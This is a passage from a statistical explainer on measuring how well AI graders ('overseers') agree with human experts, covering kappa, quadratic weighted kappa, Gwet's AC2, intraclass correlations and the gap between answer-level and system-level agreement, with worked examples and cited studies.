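| 50% / 90% | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.333 | 0.200 |

A gap between phi and kappa is a sign that the overseer's pass rate has drifted from the experts', but a modest drift produces only a very small gap. Neither statistic shows the direction of the drift, because swapping the two disagreement counts, b and c, leaves both statistics unchanged. Reporting the two pass rates is more informative.

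Some overseers can also respond "cannot assess," and researchers must decide how to count those responses. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 answers in which each grader declines to assess 20. Leaving out every answer that either grader declined gives a kappa of 0.42. Counting "cannot assess" as a fail gives 0.39, and treating it as a third category gives 0.37. The first figure describes the overseer's performance on only the 70 answers that both graders assessed.

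Pooling different criteria can have a much larger effect. Suppose 80 percent of answers meet one criterion in a rubric, with a kappa of 0.9, and 5 percent meet another, with a kappa of 0.2. The average kappa is 0.55. But if the overseer's pass rates match the experts' and all the verdicts are pooled before computing kappa, the result is about 0.89. Much of that agreement comes from both graders passing most answers on the first criterion and failing most on the second, which requires no skill at judging individual answers.

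### Raw agreement and kappa for 21 AI judges

An overseer's kappa can be far lower than its raw agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI models on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between two chatbot answers. Experts and models could prefer either answer or call a tie. Every model's raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with a raw agreement of 84.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest raw agreement, 85.1 percent, but ranked fourth by kappa.

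The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only a small part of it. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

raw agreement − kappa = (1 − raw agreement) × chance agreement / (1 − chance agreement)

If three verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and the gap between raw agreement and kappa is half the disagreement rate. An overseer with 85 percent agreement would then have a kappa of about 0.78, but the paper gives 0.48 as typical. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from ties. Norman and colleagues left out the comparisons that experts had called ties when they computed raw agreement, but seem to have kept them for kappa. If so, the two figures describe different sets of comparisons, and the gap is due more to the models' difficulty with ties than to lucky agreement.

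The gap was smaller on the two other benchmarks, averaging 24 points on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct, and 10 points on RewardBench, where they record which answer is better. When two graders use the same mix of labels, chance agreement is lowest if all labels are equally common, so the paper is wrong to explain the smaller gap by saying that balanced labels raise chance agreement. The RewardBench result fits the formula well without that explanation. With two balanced labels, the gap should equal the disagreement rate, and the models disagreed with the labels on about 9 percent of pairs.

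RewardBench also shows how strongly kappa depends on the mix of labels. The usual setup for testing AI judges on it puts the better answer first in every pair, so the correct verdict is always "first." Observed and chance agreement then both equal the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first answer, so kappa is zero however accurate the judge is. After Norman and colleagues randomized the order within each pair, the same judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

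### When one grade is common

A similar problem arises when nearly all answers get the same grade. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023) give an example in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* where two raters score 1,000 essays and differ on only four, yet QWK is just 0.49. They call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, but a rater who gave every essay a 9 would agree with either of the two raters on 996 essays, exactly as often as the two agree with each other. The raw agreement is therefore no evidence of skill, and the QWK depends on the five essays that did not get a 9 from both raters. A sample like this can't show whether either rater is good at scoring essays.

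*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of essays by graduate students writing in a second language, has a milder version of the problem. Both human and AI scores clustered around their averages, so the paper also reports the share of scores within one point of each other. This measure helps readers judge the size of the errors, but giving every essay the same score near the average would also do well on it.

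QWK can also ignore agreement on the middle grade altogether. Warrens constructs three tables of scores from 1 to 3 that differ only in how many answers get a 2 from both graders:

| Answers that both grade 2 | All answers | Exact agreement | Plain kappa | Linear kappa | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 45% | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 50 | 68% | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 71 | 100 | 84% | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

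In all three tables, the first grader gives as many 1s as 3s, so the mean of that grader's scores is 2. The total squared gap expected by chance then equals the total squared distance of both graders' scores from 2. An extra answer that both graders score as 2 adds nothing to this total or to the total of actual squared errors, so QWK stays the same.

In another of Warrens's tables, two graders agree exactly on 20 of 30 answers and QWK is zero. Whatever score from 1 to 3 the first grader gives an answer, the second grader is as likely to give it a 1 as a 3. The second grader's average is therefore 2 for each of the first grader's scores, so the covariance between their scores is zero, which makes QWK zero.

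Warrens regards these results as a reason to prefer linear weights, which gave 0.20 for the table with 20 matches. QWK is misleading if readers want to know how often an overseer gives the expert's grade, but its value of zero for that table is fair if they want to know whether the overseer separates good answers from bad ones.

Doewes and colleagues show the same sensitivity in real essays scored from 0 to 3. Their scoring model had 66 percent exact agreement and a QWK of 0.765. They then changed which grades the matching scores fell on, keeping the number of matches and all the errors the same. QWK fell to 0.599 when most matches were at grade 1 and rose to 0.855 when most were at one end of the scale. Matches far from the average increase the variance of both sets of scores, so the same errors are smaller relative to it.

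### Spread and number of grades

An offset lowers QWK more when the answers are similar in quality. The lenient overseer's extra point gives it a QWK of 0.88 on all eight proofs, but only 0.57 on proofs 4, 5 and 6, where the expert grades run from 3 to 5. Pearson's r is 1.00 in both cases.

Doewes and colleagues use two examples to illustrate what they call the effect of the rating scale. When one rater gives scores of 1, 2, 3 and the other gives 2, 1, 3, QWK is 0.50. Changing the last score from 3 to 4 for both raters raises it to 0.79, although the disagreements are the same. The increase comes from the wider spread of the scores, not from the extra grade on the scale.

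The number of grades can matter as well. Warrens cites a finding by Brenner and Kliebsch that QWK tends to rise with it. Doewes and colleagues tested the consequences on essays from a public scoring competition, each with two human scores. They trained scoring models to predict either the mean of the two scores or their sum. These are the results for one set of essays:

| | Mean of the two scores | Sum of the two scores |
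|---|---|---|
| Plain kappa | 0.525 | 0.347 |
| Linear kappa | 0.609 | 0.599 |
| QWK | 0.714 | 0.784 |

The increase in QWK probably comes from rounding, because a mean of 3.5 has to become a whole grade, while a sum of 7 keeps the half point. Doubling every score can't explain it, since that multiplies each term in the QWK formula by four and leaves QWK unchanged. On another set of essays, using the sum raised QWK from 0.675 to 0.702, enough to pass the common acceptance threshold of 0.70. The researchers prefer linear kappa because it changed much less overall, though they note that it would need a new threshold.

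Using more grades doesn't always raise QWK. If the eight proofs had only pass or fail grades, with a pass mark of 4, the compressed overseer, which has the lowest QWK on the full scale, would get 1.00 and the other two would get 0.75 each.

### High QWK with modest exact agreement

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, used GPT-5.4-mini to score how much of a hidden scientific law another model had recovered. The scale had five levels, from 0 for an unrelated formula to 1 for the complete law. Five experts scored 135 of the same formulas, and their majority verdict was the reference grade. GPT-5.4-mini matched the reference grade on only 66.7 percent of these formulas, but its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.84. The QWK between pairs of experts ranged from 0.74 to 0.90.

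Both figures are correct. Of the 45 mismatches, 43 were off by a single level, and quadratic weights barely penalize those. The researchers argue that QWK is the right summary because exact agreement counts a near miss the same as a large error. That is reasonable for the average scores they report, but they also report how often each model recovered the complete law, which depends on the difference between 0.75 and 1. A separate agreement rate for "complete" versus "incomplete" would be more useful for that count.

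The sample also made a high QWK more likely, because the researchers chose answers evenly across the levels GPT-5.4-mini had assigned. If both sets of scores had had half the variance, with the same errors, QWK would have been about 0.68, assuming a negligible offset. The researchers note that their agreement figures describe this sample, not the benchmark's usual mix of answers.

### Verbal labels as thresholds

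Researchers often describe kappa values using Landis and Koch's scale, in which values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair," up to 0.60 "moderate," up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect." *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a paper on automated essay scoring, applies nearly the same labels to QWK. It also warns that QWK depends on the score distribution and how the scale is defined, and that a squared penalty may not match what the rubric means.

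The labels make little sense unless the reader knows which weights were used. The lenient overseer's agreement is worse than chance by plain kappa, "moderate" by linear kappa and "almost perfect" by QWK. The one-blunder overseer's agreement falls from "almost perfect" by plain kappa to "substantial" by linear kappa and "moderate" by QWK.

Whether an overseer passes a fixed QWK threshold such as 0.70 can likewise depend on the spread of the answers. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows that the highest QWK even a perfect overseer could reach also varies between datasets, because of noise in the human grades.

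### Gwet's AC2

Some researchers want to replace QWK with AC2, a coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet. *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* (Albatarni and Elsayed, 2026) found that QWK can be unstable or misleading depending on the size of the dataset, the balance of grades and the score range. The paper recommends variants of AC2 as more reliable.

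AC2 has the same form as kappa and can use the same weights, with observed agreement now meaning the average credit per answer. The difference is in the chance term:

chance agreement = W / [q × (q − 1)] × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + … + p_q × (1 − p_q)]

Here q is the number of grades on the scale, W is the total credit over all q × q pairs of grades, and each p is the share of the two graders' pooled scores that equal a particular grade. When nearly every answer gets the same grade, kappa's chance agreement approaches 1, while AC2's approaches zero. In the example with 1,000 essays, AC2 would therefore be close to 1.

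AC2 removes the paradox by giving credit for agreement that requires no skill. In the pass-or-fail example where experts pass 10 answers out of 100, an overseer who fails everything has a kappa of zero and an AC2 of 0.89. The real overseer, who passes half of the good answers and none of the bad ones, has a kappa of 0.64 and an AC2 of 0.94.

The problem also occurs when grades aren't lopsided, as the eight proofs show. With quadratic weights, AC2 is 0.91 for the lenient overseer, 0.85 for the compressed overseer and 0.63 for the one-blunder overseer. An overseer that gave every proof a 3 would get an AC2 of 0.81 but a QWK of zero. An AC2 of 0.8 can therefore come from good grading or from giving every proof the same score, and readers need the AC2 of a constant score to tell which.

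## Intraclass correlation

An intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the graders. An ICC near 1 means it hardly matters who graded an answer, while one near 0 means the scores contain almost no information about the answers. Unlike Pearson correlation, an ICC can cover any number of graders at once.

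The ICC has several versions, which can give very different values for the same data. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, give an example in which four judges each rated the same six subjects. The ICC ranges from 0.17 to 0.91, depending on the version.

### Variance between answers, between graders and left over

All versions start from a model of how a score arises:

score = overall mean + answer effect + grader effect + residual

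The answer effect is how much better or worse an answer is than average, and the grader effect is how lenient or severe a grader is in general. The residual is whatever remains, including random noise and any tendency of one grader to favor a particular answer. If each grader scores each answer only once, these two parts can't be separated.

Analysis of variance estimates how much each effect varies. For n answers that all k graders have scored, the calculation has four steps.

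1. Average the k scores for each answer. The variance of these averages, multiplied by k, is the mean square between answers (MSA).
2. Average the n scores from each grader. The variance of these averages, multiplied by n, is the mean square between graders (MSG).
3. From each score, subtract the answer's average and the grader's average, and add the overall mean. Square the results, add them up and divide by (n − 1) × (k − 1). This is the residual mean square (MSR).
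4. The averages in steps 1 and 2 also contain some of the residual, so subtract it:

variance between answers = (MSA − MSR) / k

variance between graders = (MSG − MSR) / n

residual variance = MSR

The divisor for the variances in steps 1 and 2 is the number of averages minus one. For each overseer, the table treats the experts together as one grader of the eight proofs and the overseer as the other.

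| | Lenient | Compressed | One-blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 8.57 | 3.29 | 6.54 |
| MSG | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.25 |
| MSR | 0.00 | 1.29 | 2.25 |
| Variance between answers | 4.29 | 1.00 | 2.14 |
| Variance between graders | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.00 |
| Residual variance | 0.00 | 1.29 | 2.25 |

The lenient overseer's extra point appears only as variance between graders. The compressed overseer scores weak proofs too high and strong ones too low, and this error appears in the residual. Its estimated variance between graders is negative, which is impossible for a real variance. This happens because the formula subtracts the small difference between the graders' averages that noise alone would usually produce, and here the averages are exactly equal.

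### Choosing a version

Shrout and Fleiss defined six versions of the intraclass correlation and numbered them. *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996) introduced more descriptive names, with A for absolute agreement and C for consistency. Both sets of names are still in use.

The choice between consistency and absolute agreement determines whether a grader's general severity counts as an error:

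consistency ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + residual variance)

absolute-agreement ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between graders + residual variance)

In Shrout and Fleiss's example, 59 percent of the variance comes from differences in the judges' severity, 29 percent from the subjects and 12 percent from the residual. Absolute agreement for a single judge is therefore 0.29, while consistency is 29/(29 + 12), or 0.71.

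Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2022), in *Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, choose between absolute agreement and consistency based on how the scores will be used. Absolute agreement is appropriate if someone will compare the scores with a pass mark, while consistency is enough if only the order of the answers or the differences between their scores matter. John Bartko argued that consistency should never count as reliability for graders. Shrout and Fleiss disagreed, because when the same judge rates everyone, that judge's severity can't affect how the ratings correlate with anything else.

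Researchers also have to choose between a two-way and a one-way analysis. The two-way analysis above requires knowing which grader gave which score. If each answer has a separate set of graders, severity can't be distinguished from noise, and a one-way analysis combines them. It replaces MSG and MSR with the mean square within answers (MSW), which is the variance of each answer's k scores, averaged over the answers. An overseer test is two-way because the same overseer scores every answer. A one-way analysis of two-way data usually gives a lower ICC.

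The remaining choice is whether the ICC should describe one grader's score or the average of k graders' scores. The last column below gives the results for Shrout and Fleiss's example.

| Names | Question | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1), ICC(1) | How reliable is one score if each answer has different graders? | (MSA − MSW) / [MSA + (k − 1) × MSW] | 0.17 |
| ICC(2,1), ICC(A,1) | Would another grader give the same score? | (MSA − MSR) / [MSA + (k − 1) × MSR + (k/n) × (MSG − MSR)] | 0.29 |
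| ICC(3,1), ICC(C,1) | Would another grader find the same differences between answers? | (MSA − MSR) / [MSA + (k − 1) × MSR] | 0.71 |
| ICC(1,k), ICC(k) | As ICC(1), for an average of k scores | (MSA − MSW) / MSA | 0.44 |
| ICC(2,k), ICC(A,k) | As ICC(A,1), for an average of k scores | (MSA − MSR) / [MSA + (MSG − MSR)/n] | 0.62 |
| ICC(3,k), ICC(C,k) | As ICC(C,1), for an average of k scores | (MSA − MSR) / MSA | 0.91 |

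Graders can also be "random", meaning a sample from a larger pool, or "fixed", meaning the only ones of interest. For two-way data, Shrout and Fleiss used absolute agreement with random graders and consistency with fixed ones. McGraw and Wong added absolute agreement with fixed graders and consistency with random ones, each for a single grader and for an average, which raised the number of versions from six to ten. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, point out that treating graders as random or fixed changes the interpretation but not the formula. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should almost never treat graders as fixed, since other people could usually have done the grading. This argument doesn't fit an AI overseer well, because a researcher who tests one particular model has not drawn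 it from a pool of models. The ICC then describes that model and doesn't predict how well another one would agree with the experts.

Many tables fall between the one-way and two-way designs. In *BenGER*, three of five reviewers graded each legal solution, so a solution could rank lower just because its reviewers were severe. For such tables, Ten Hove and colleagues count a share of the variance between graders as error, even in the consistency ICC. The share depends on how much the sets of graders overlap. If each solution's three reviewers were chosen at random from the five, the share would be about 1/3 − 1/5, or 13 percent. It would be zero if the same three people had reviewed every solution.

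### Pearson, consistency and QWK compared

The single-grader ICCs for the eight proofs are easiest to understand next to Pearson correlation and QWK.

| | Lenient | Compressed | One-blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| QWK | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The consistency ICC heavily penalizes an overseer who compresses the scale. It stays at 1 if one grader's scores equal the other's plus a constant, but falls below 1 if one grader's scores are a multiple of the other's. An overseer who reported 3 plus a tenth of the expert grade would have a Pearson correlation of 1.00 and a consistency ICC of 0.20.

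The reason is visible in the formulas for two graders. In *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021), Pearson, consistency ICC and QWK all have the covariance in the numerator. Writing SDₒ and SDₑ for the two standard deviations, and using n as the divisor throughout, gives

Pearson = 2 × covariance / [2 × SDₒ × SDₑ]

consistency ICC = 2 × covariance / [2 × SDₒ × SDₑ + (SDₒ − SDₑ)²]

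QWK = 2 × covariance / [2 × SDₒ × SDₑ + (SDₒ − SDₑ)² + (difference in means)²]

The consistency ICC penalizes a difference in spread, which Pearson does not, and QWK also penalizes an offset. For the compressed overseer, the numerator of all three is twice the covariance, or 1.75. The denominator is 1.94 for Pearson and 4.00 for both the consistency ICC and QWK, which are equal because this overseer has no offset.

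These differences are often small when both graders are people. In one of de Raadt and colleagues' examples, two observers rated a teacher on 35 points, with a Pearson correlation of 0.83, a consistency ICC of 0.81 and a QWK of 0.77. Across their data, Pearson and the consistency ICC almost always led to the same conclusion about reliability, and QWK usually did too. But they show that the three statistics stay close only if the graders' scores have similar means and variances. AI overseers often don't meet that condition. In Sunkavalli's essay data, for example, there were offsets of up to 189 points.

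Joseph Fleiss and Jacob Cohen showed in 1973 that QWK nearly equals the absolute-agreement ICC when there are many answers. *Corrected Zegers-ten Berge Coefficients Are Special Cases of Cohen's Weighted Kappa* (Warrens, 2014) gives a formula for QWK that is the same as the one for ICC(A,1), except that the last term in the denominator is k/(n − 1) × MSG instead of (k/n) × (MSG − MSR). Unlike QWK, the ICC subtracts the difference in means that noise would be expected to produce. If each proof and its scores were copied ten times, the absolute-agreement ICC would be 0.88, 0.44 and 0.46 for the three overseers, and QWK would stay at 0.88, 0.44 and 0.45.

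Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing all three single-grader versions instead of choosing one in advance. If the consistency ICC is clearly higher than the absolute-agreement ICC, the graders differ in severity. The one-way version is then misleading, and researchers should report the other two. Adding Pearson also reveals compression, which lowers the consistency ICC but not necessarily Pearson. The one-blunder overseer has about the same value on every version, so its problem is neither severity nor spread.

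### Reporting an average as if it were one grader

Averaging over more graders raises the ICC because it divides the error variance by the number of graders but leaves the variance between answers unchanged. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the result for an average of m graders:

ICC of the average = m × single ICC / [1 + (m − 1) × single ICC]

| Single ICC | 2 graders | 3 graders | 5 graders | 10 graders | 30 graders |
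|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The formula also works in reverse, to plan a study:

graders needed = target × (1 − single ICC) / [single ICC × (1 − target)]

Averaging the grades of four graders raises the ICC from 0.50 for a single grader to 0.80, while raising it from 0.30 to 0.90 takes 21 graders. Shrout and Fleiss advise using the lower end of the confidence interval from a pilot study as the single-grader ICC, because the estimate itself may be too high.

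Readers can infer little about a single grader from a high ICC for an average unless they know how many scores were averaged. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study in which 30 observers rated the interpersonal warmth of 15 people. The averages had an ICC of 0.90, which was the right figure for the analysis. But the researcher then drew conclusions about single observers without reporting the ICC for one observer, which was below 0.30. The Spearman–Brown formula puts it at about 0.23.

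With enough graders, the ICC of the average score no longer distinguishes good graders from bad ones. *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment* divided players of a rating game into four groups of about 250 to 280 according to their points in the game. The players judged the completeness of six items. The ICC for absolute agreement was 0.51, 0.67, 0.74 and 0.77 for a single player in the four groups, while the ICC of the average was 1.00 in every group.

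When an overseer test has one column of expert grades and one of overseer scores, the average version measures the reliability of the mean of the two columns. Hardly anyone needs that mean, since the overseer is meant to work without the expert. Reporting the average version would raise the consistency ICC from 0.44 to 0.61 for the compressed overseer and from 0.49 to 0.66 for the one-blunder overseer.

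### Comparing answers with different spreads of quality

Range restriction lowers an ICC just as it lowers a correlation. If the error variance is 1, the ICC is 0.80 when the variance between answers is 4, 0.50 when it is 1 and 0.20 when it is 0.25, although the graders are equally accurate in all three cases.

Koo and Li likewise warn that a low ICC may reflect similar subjects or a small sample instead of poor grading. They say there are no standard values for acceptable reliability, but suggest calling an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. They intend these labels only for studies with at least 30 varied subjects and three graders, and apply them to the whole confidence interval. For the one-blunder overseer, Shrout and Fleiss's method gives a 95 percent interval from −0.26 to 0.87, so eight proofs are too few to tell whether its reliability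 is poor or good. The labels also depend on the version of the ICC, and the judges in Shrout and Fleiss's example are "poor" by ICC(1,1) but "excellent" by ICC(3,k).

### How the grading scale changes the ICC

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the range of the scale affects agreement between people and AI models. They took 25 items from each of six benchmarks:

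- STS-B, on whether two sentences mean the same thing
- ToxiGen, on toxic language
- MoralChoice, on moral dilemmas
- TruthfulQA, on the truth of answers
- MT-Bench, on answers to general questions
- SummEval, on summaries

Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored all 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The students used each scale in a separate session, with about a week or more between sessions.

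The table shows the main results. The figures for people and models together are absolute-agreement ICCs, and the last column averages the six models' separate results.

| Scale | Among people | Among models | Average person vs. average model | Average person vs. one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 0.73 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 0.70 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 0.72 |

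The 0.853 figure comes from the single-grader formula, but each of the two "graders" is an average. One is the average of twelve people's scores, and the other is the average of six models' scores. Someone who uses only one of the models should expect lower agreement. On the 0–5 scale, the single-model figures ranged from 0.596 for Mistral 7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o.

The ICCs among people and among models appear to be average versions too. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC was 0.933 for the six women and 0.904 for the six men. Both are close to the 0.92 that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts for half of a twelve-person panel with an ICC of 0.957. The same formula gives an ICC of about 0.65 for a single person and about 0.74 for a single model. On the summaries, where the models' ICC was 0.573, it gives only 0.18 for a single model.

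Li and colleagues suggest that changing the range changes how raters calibrate their scores, but they didn't test how. Everyone could use fractions, so the number of available scores can't be the explanation. The average error was also slightly larger on the 0–10 scale (12.2 percent of the range) than on the 0–5 scale (11.1 percent), so a change in the spread of the scores is not the whole explanation.

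Part of the effect may come from a few of the students. The ICC among the men fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while the ICC among the women barely changed, from 0.933 to 0.932. Agreement with the models also fell much further for the men, from 0.839 to 0.751, than for the women, from 0.831 to 0.805. With only six people in each group, one or two men who used the 0–10 scale differently could have caused much of the drop, and it might not appear in another group of students.

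The best scale also varied by benchmark. The 0–5 scale had the highest ICC on four of the six, but 0–10 was best on MT-Bench and 0–100 on STS-B. With only 25 items per benchmark, many of these differences could be due to chance. Li and colleagues also repeated the test on two models at four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The 0–5 scale beat 0–10 in all eight comparisons. Against 0–100, it won five, tied one and lost two. For these raters, this is evidence that 0–5 is better than 0–10, but only weak evidence that it is better than 0–100.

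The choice of scale can also change how a model rates particular answers. Li and colleagues converted all scores to the same range and computed the ICC among each model's scores on the three scales. It averaged 0.958 on MoralChoice but 0.740 on MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B's ICC was 0.479.

Human–model agreement varied much more with the benchmark than with the scale, and much of that variation reflects how spread out each benchmark's scores were. On the 0–5 scale, the average error was 10.0 percent of the range on SummEval and 10.2 percent on STS-B, yet the ICCs were 0.582 and 0.905. If the errors were distributed similarly, the STS-B scores must have been about twice as spread out. MT-Bench had the smallest average error of all six benchmarks, 8.5 percent, and the lowest ICC, 0.517.

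## Agreement on single answers and agreement on system averages

An overseer can agree closely with experts about which systems are best and still judge single answers poorly. The reverse also happens. Averaging a system's scores removes some of the overseer's errors but not others, so agreement about systems depends on whether the errors affect all systems alike or favor some.

### Four calculations from one table

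Suppose every system has answered every task. Each grader's score for an answer then has four parts:

score = overall mean + system effect + task effect + remainder

The system effect is how much better or worse a system's answers are than average. The task effect is how much easier or harder the task is than average, and the remainder is specific to the individual answer. The expert and the overseer may disagree about any of these parts, and four calculations use different combinations of them.

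| Calculation | Method | System effects | Task effects | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Correlate all answers in one list | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Within task | Compare only answers to the same task | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| Within system | Compare only answers by the same system | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| System-level | Average each system's scores and correlate the averages | Kept | Removed | Divided by the number of tasks (its variance) |

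Task effects cancel out of comparisons between system averages only if every system did the same tasks, because a hard task then lowers every average by the same amount. For the two "within" calculations, researchers either compute a correlation for each task or system and average the results, or subtract each task's or system's average from both columns and compute one correlation over what is left.

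The choice of correlation matters a great deal for an overseer who can tell how hard a task is but nothing else. Suppose system effects have a variance of 1 in both columns, and task effects and remainders each have a variance of 4. If the overseer matches the experts only on the task effects, its pooled correlation is 4/9 (0.44) and its within-system correlation is 4/8 (0.50). Its within-task and system-level correlations are both zero, so its scores don't help in choosing between two answers or two systems.

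To apply the four calculations to the eight proofs, suppose systems A, B, C and D each tried the same two problems. A wrote proofs 1 and 2, B wrote 3 and 4, C wrote 5 and 6, and D wrote 7 and 8. The odd-numbered proofs answer the first problem. The systems' average expert grades are 1, 2.5, 4.5 and 6.

| Pearson correlation | Lenient | Compressed | One-blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
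| Within task | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Within system | 1.00 | Undefined | 0.23 |
| System-level | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

The compressed overseer gave the same score to both proofs by each system, so its within-system correlation is undefined. Its scores separate the two weaker systems from the two stronger ones, but they don't show which of a system's two proofs is better. The one-blunder overseer agrees better with the expert grades at the system level because averaging halves its six-point error, though the error still drops system D from first place to second.

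### How variance produces the difference

The gap between pooled and system-level agreement follows from the variances. To keep the formulas short, suppose the tasks are equally hard and both graders' scores have the same variances. Let B be the variance between systems and W the variance among answers by one system. Let r_B be the correlation between the graders' system effects, and r_W the correlation between their scores for answers by one system.

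1. The system effect and the remainder are unrelated, so their variances add up. Each column has a variance of B + W.
2. Their covariances add up too, which gives a covariance between the columns of r_B × B + r_W × W. Dividing by the variance gives the pooled correlation:

   pooled r = (r_B × B + r_W × W) / (B + W)

3. Averaging n answers by one system leaves the system effect unchanged, because it is the same in every answer. The remainder differs from answer to answer, so averaging divides its variance and covariance by n:

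   system-level r = (r_B × B + r_W × W/n) / (B + W/n)

The pooled correlation and the system-level correlation are both weighted averages of r_B and r_W. Most of the variance in single answers usually lies within systems, so the pooled correlation is close to r_W. As n grows, the weight on r_W in the system-level correlation shrinks, and that correlation approaches r_B.

In the first case, the standard deviation is 1 point between systems and 3 points within them, so B is 1 and W is 9. The overseer's system effects are perfectly correlated with the experts' (r_B = 1), but the overseer is poor at judging which of one system's answers are better (r_W = 0.2). In the second case, the variances are the same and the overseer is excellent at comparing answers by one system (r_W = 0.9). But it gives some systems higher scores for their writing style, and its system effects are uncorrelated with the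 experts' (r_B = 0).

| Answers per system | Case one: r_B = 1, r_W = 0.2 | Case two: r_B = 0, r_W = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as pooled) | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A researcher who looked only at the pooled correlations would choose the second overseer and then use it to rank systems almost at random.

System-level agreement also depends on how much the systems differ. If the standard deviation between systems in case one were 0.2 points instead of 1, the correlation with 100 answers per system would be 0.45, not 0.93. This is range restriction again, applied to systems instead of answers. An overseer who reliably separates a weak model from a strong one may be unable to rank five versions of the same model.

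### Errors that more answers do not remove

An overseer's error on an answer can combine a general offset, a bias toward the system that wrote the answer and an error specific to that answer. The offset raises or lowers every system's average equally, so it doesn't affect their order. Averaging a system's scores over n answers divides the standard deviation of the answer-specific error by √n but leaves the bias toward the system unchanged.

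For example, suppose an overseer's errors on single answers have a standard deviation of 3 points, and it overrates one system by half a point. With 100 answers, random error in that system's average has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, which could hide the bias. With 900 answers, the random error falls to 0.1 points, but the bias is still half a point. The overseer will then nearly always rank the overrated system above an equally good rival, and the difference will look statistically significant.

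### Simpson's paradox

Pooling can reverse the sign of a correlation. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

Suppose one system's three answers have expert grades of 1, 2 and 3, and the overseer gives them 3, 2 and 1. Another system's answers have expert grades of 5, 6 and 7, and the overseer gives them 7, 6 and 5. Within each system, the overseer ranks the answers in reverse order, so the correlation is −1. The pooled correlation across all six answers is 0.71, because the overseer and the experts both score the second system higher, and the gap between the systems is large compared with the differences within each one.

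Differences between tasks can cause the opposite error. In the next table, three systems each answer an easy task and a hard one, and the overseer gives too much credit for attempting the hard one.

| | Easy task: expert / overseer | Hard task: expert / overseer | Average: expert / overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5 / 1 | 1 / 5 | 3 / 3 |
| System B | 6 / 2 | 2 / 6 | 4 / 4 |
| System C | 7 / 3 | 3 / 7 | 5 / 5 |

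The pooled correlation is −0.71, yet the correlation within each task is 1.00 and the system averages match exactly. Real data are rarely this extreme, but a pooled correlation always mixes the graders' agreement about tasks, systems and single answers. Plotting the scores twice, colored once by system and once by task, shows which of these produces the pooled correlation.

### Olympiad proofs at two levels

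*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* reports agreement on system averages and on single proofs. Its automatic grader is built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and receives the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. The researchers averaged the grader's scores for each model over 30 basic and 30 advanced problems and compared them with the averages of human experts' grades. Across 14 models, the Pearson correlation was 0.96 for the basic problems and 0.93 for the advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems from Google DeepMind's preparation for the 2025 olympiad, the correlation was 0.87 on the advanced problems.

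A second test used 1,000 single solutions to the advanced problems. Models labeled each one correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect, and the researchers converted these labels to 7, 6, 1 and 0 points to compute the mean absolute error. The table gives this error as a share of the seven-point maximum.

| Model as grader | Right category | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54.0% | 20.2% |
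| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| Gemini Deep Think (olympiad version) | 50.2% | 18.4% |
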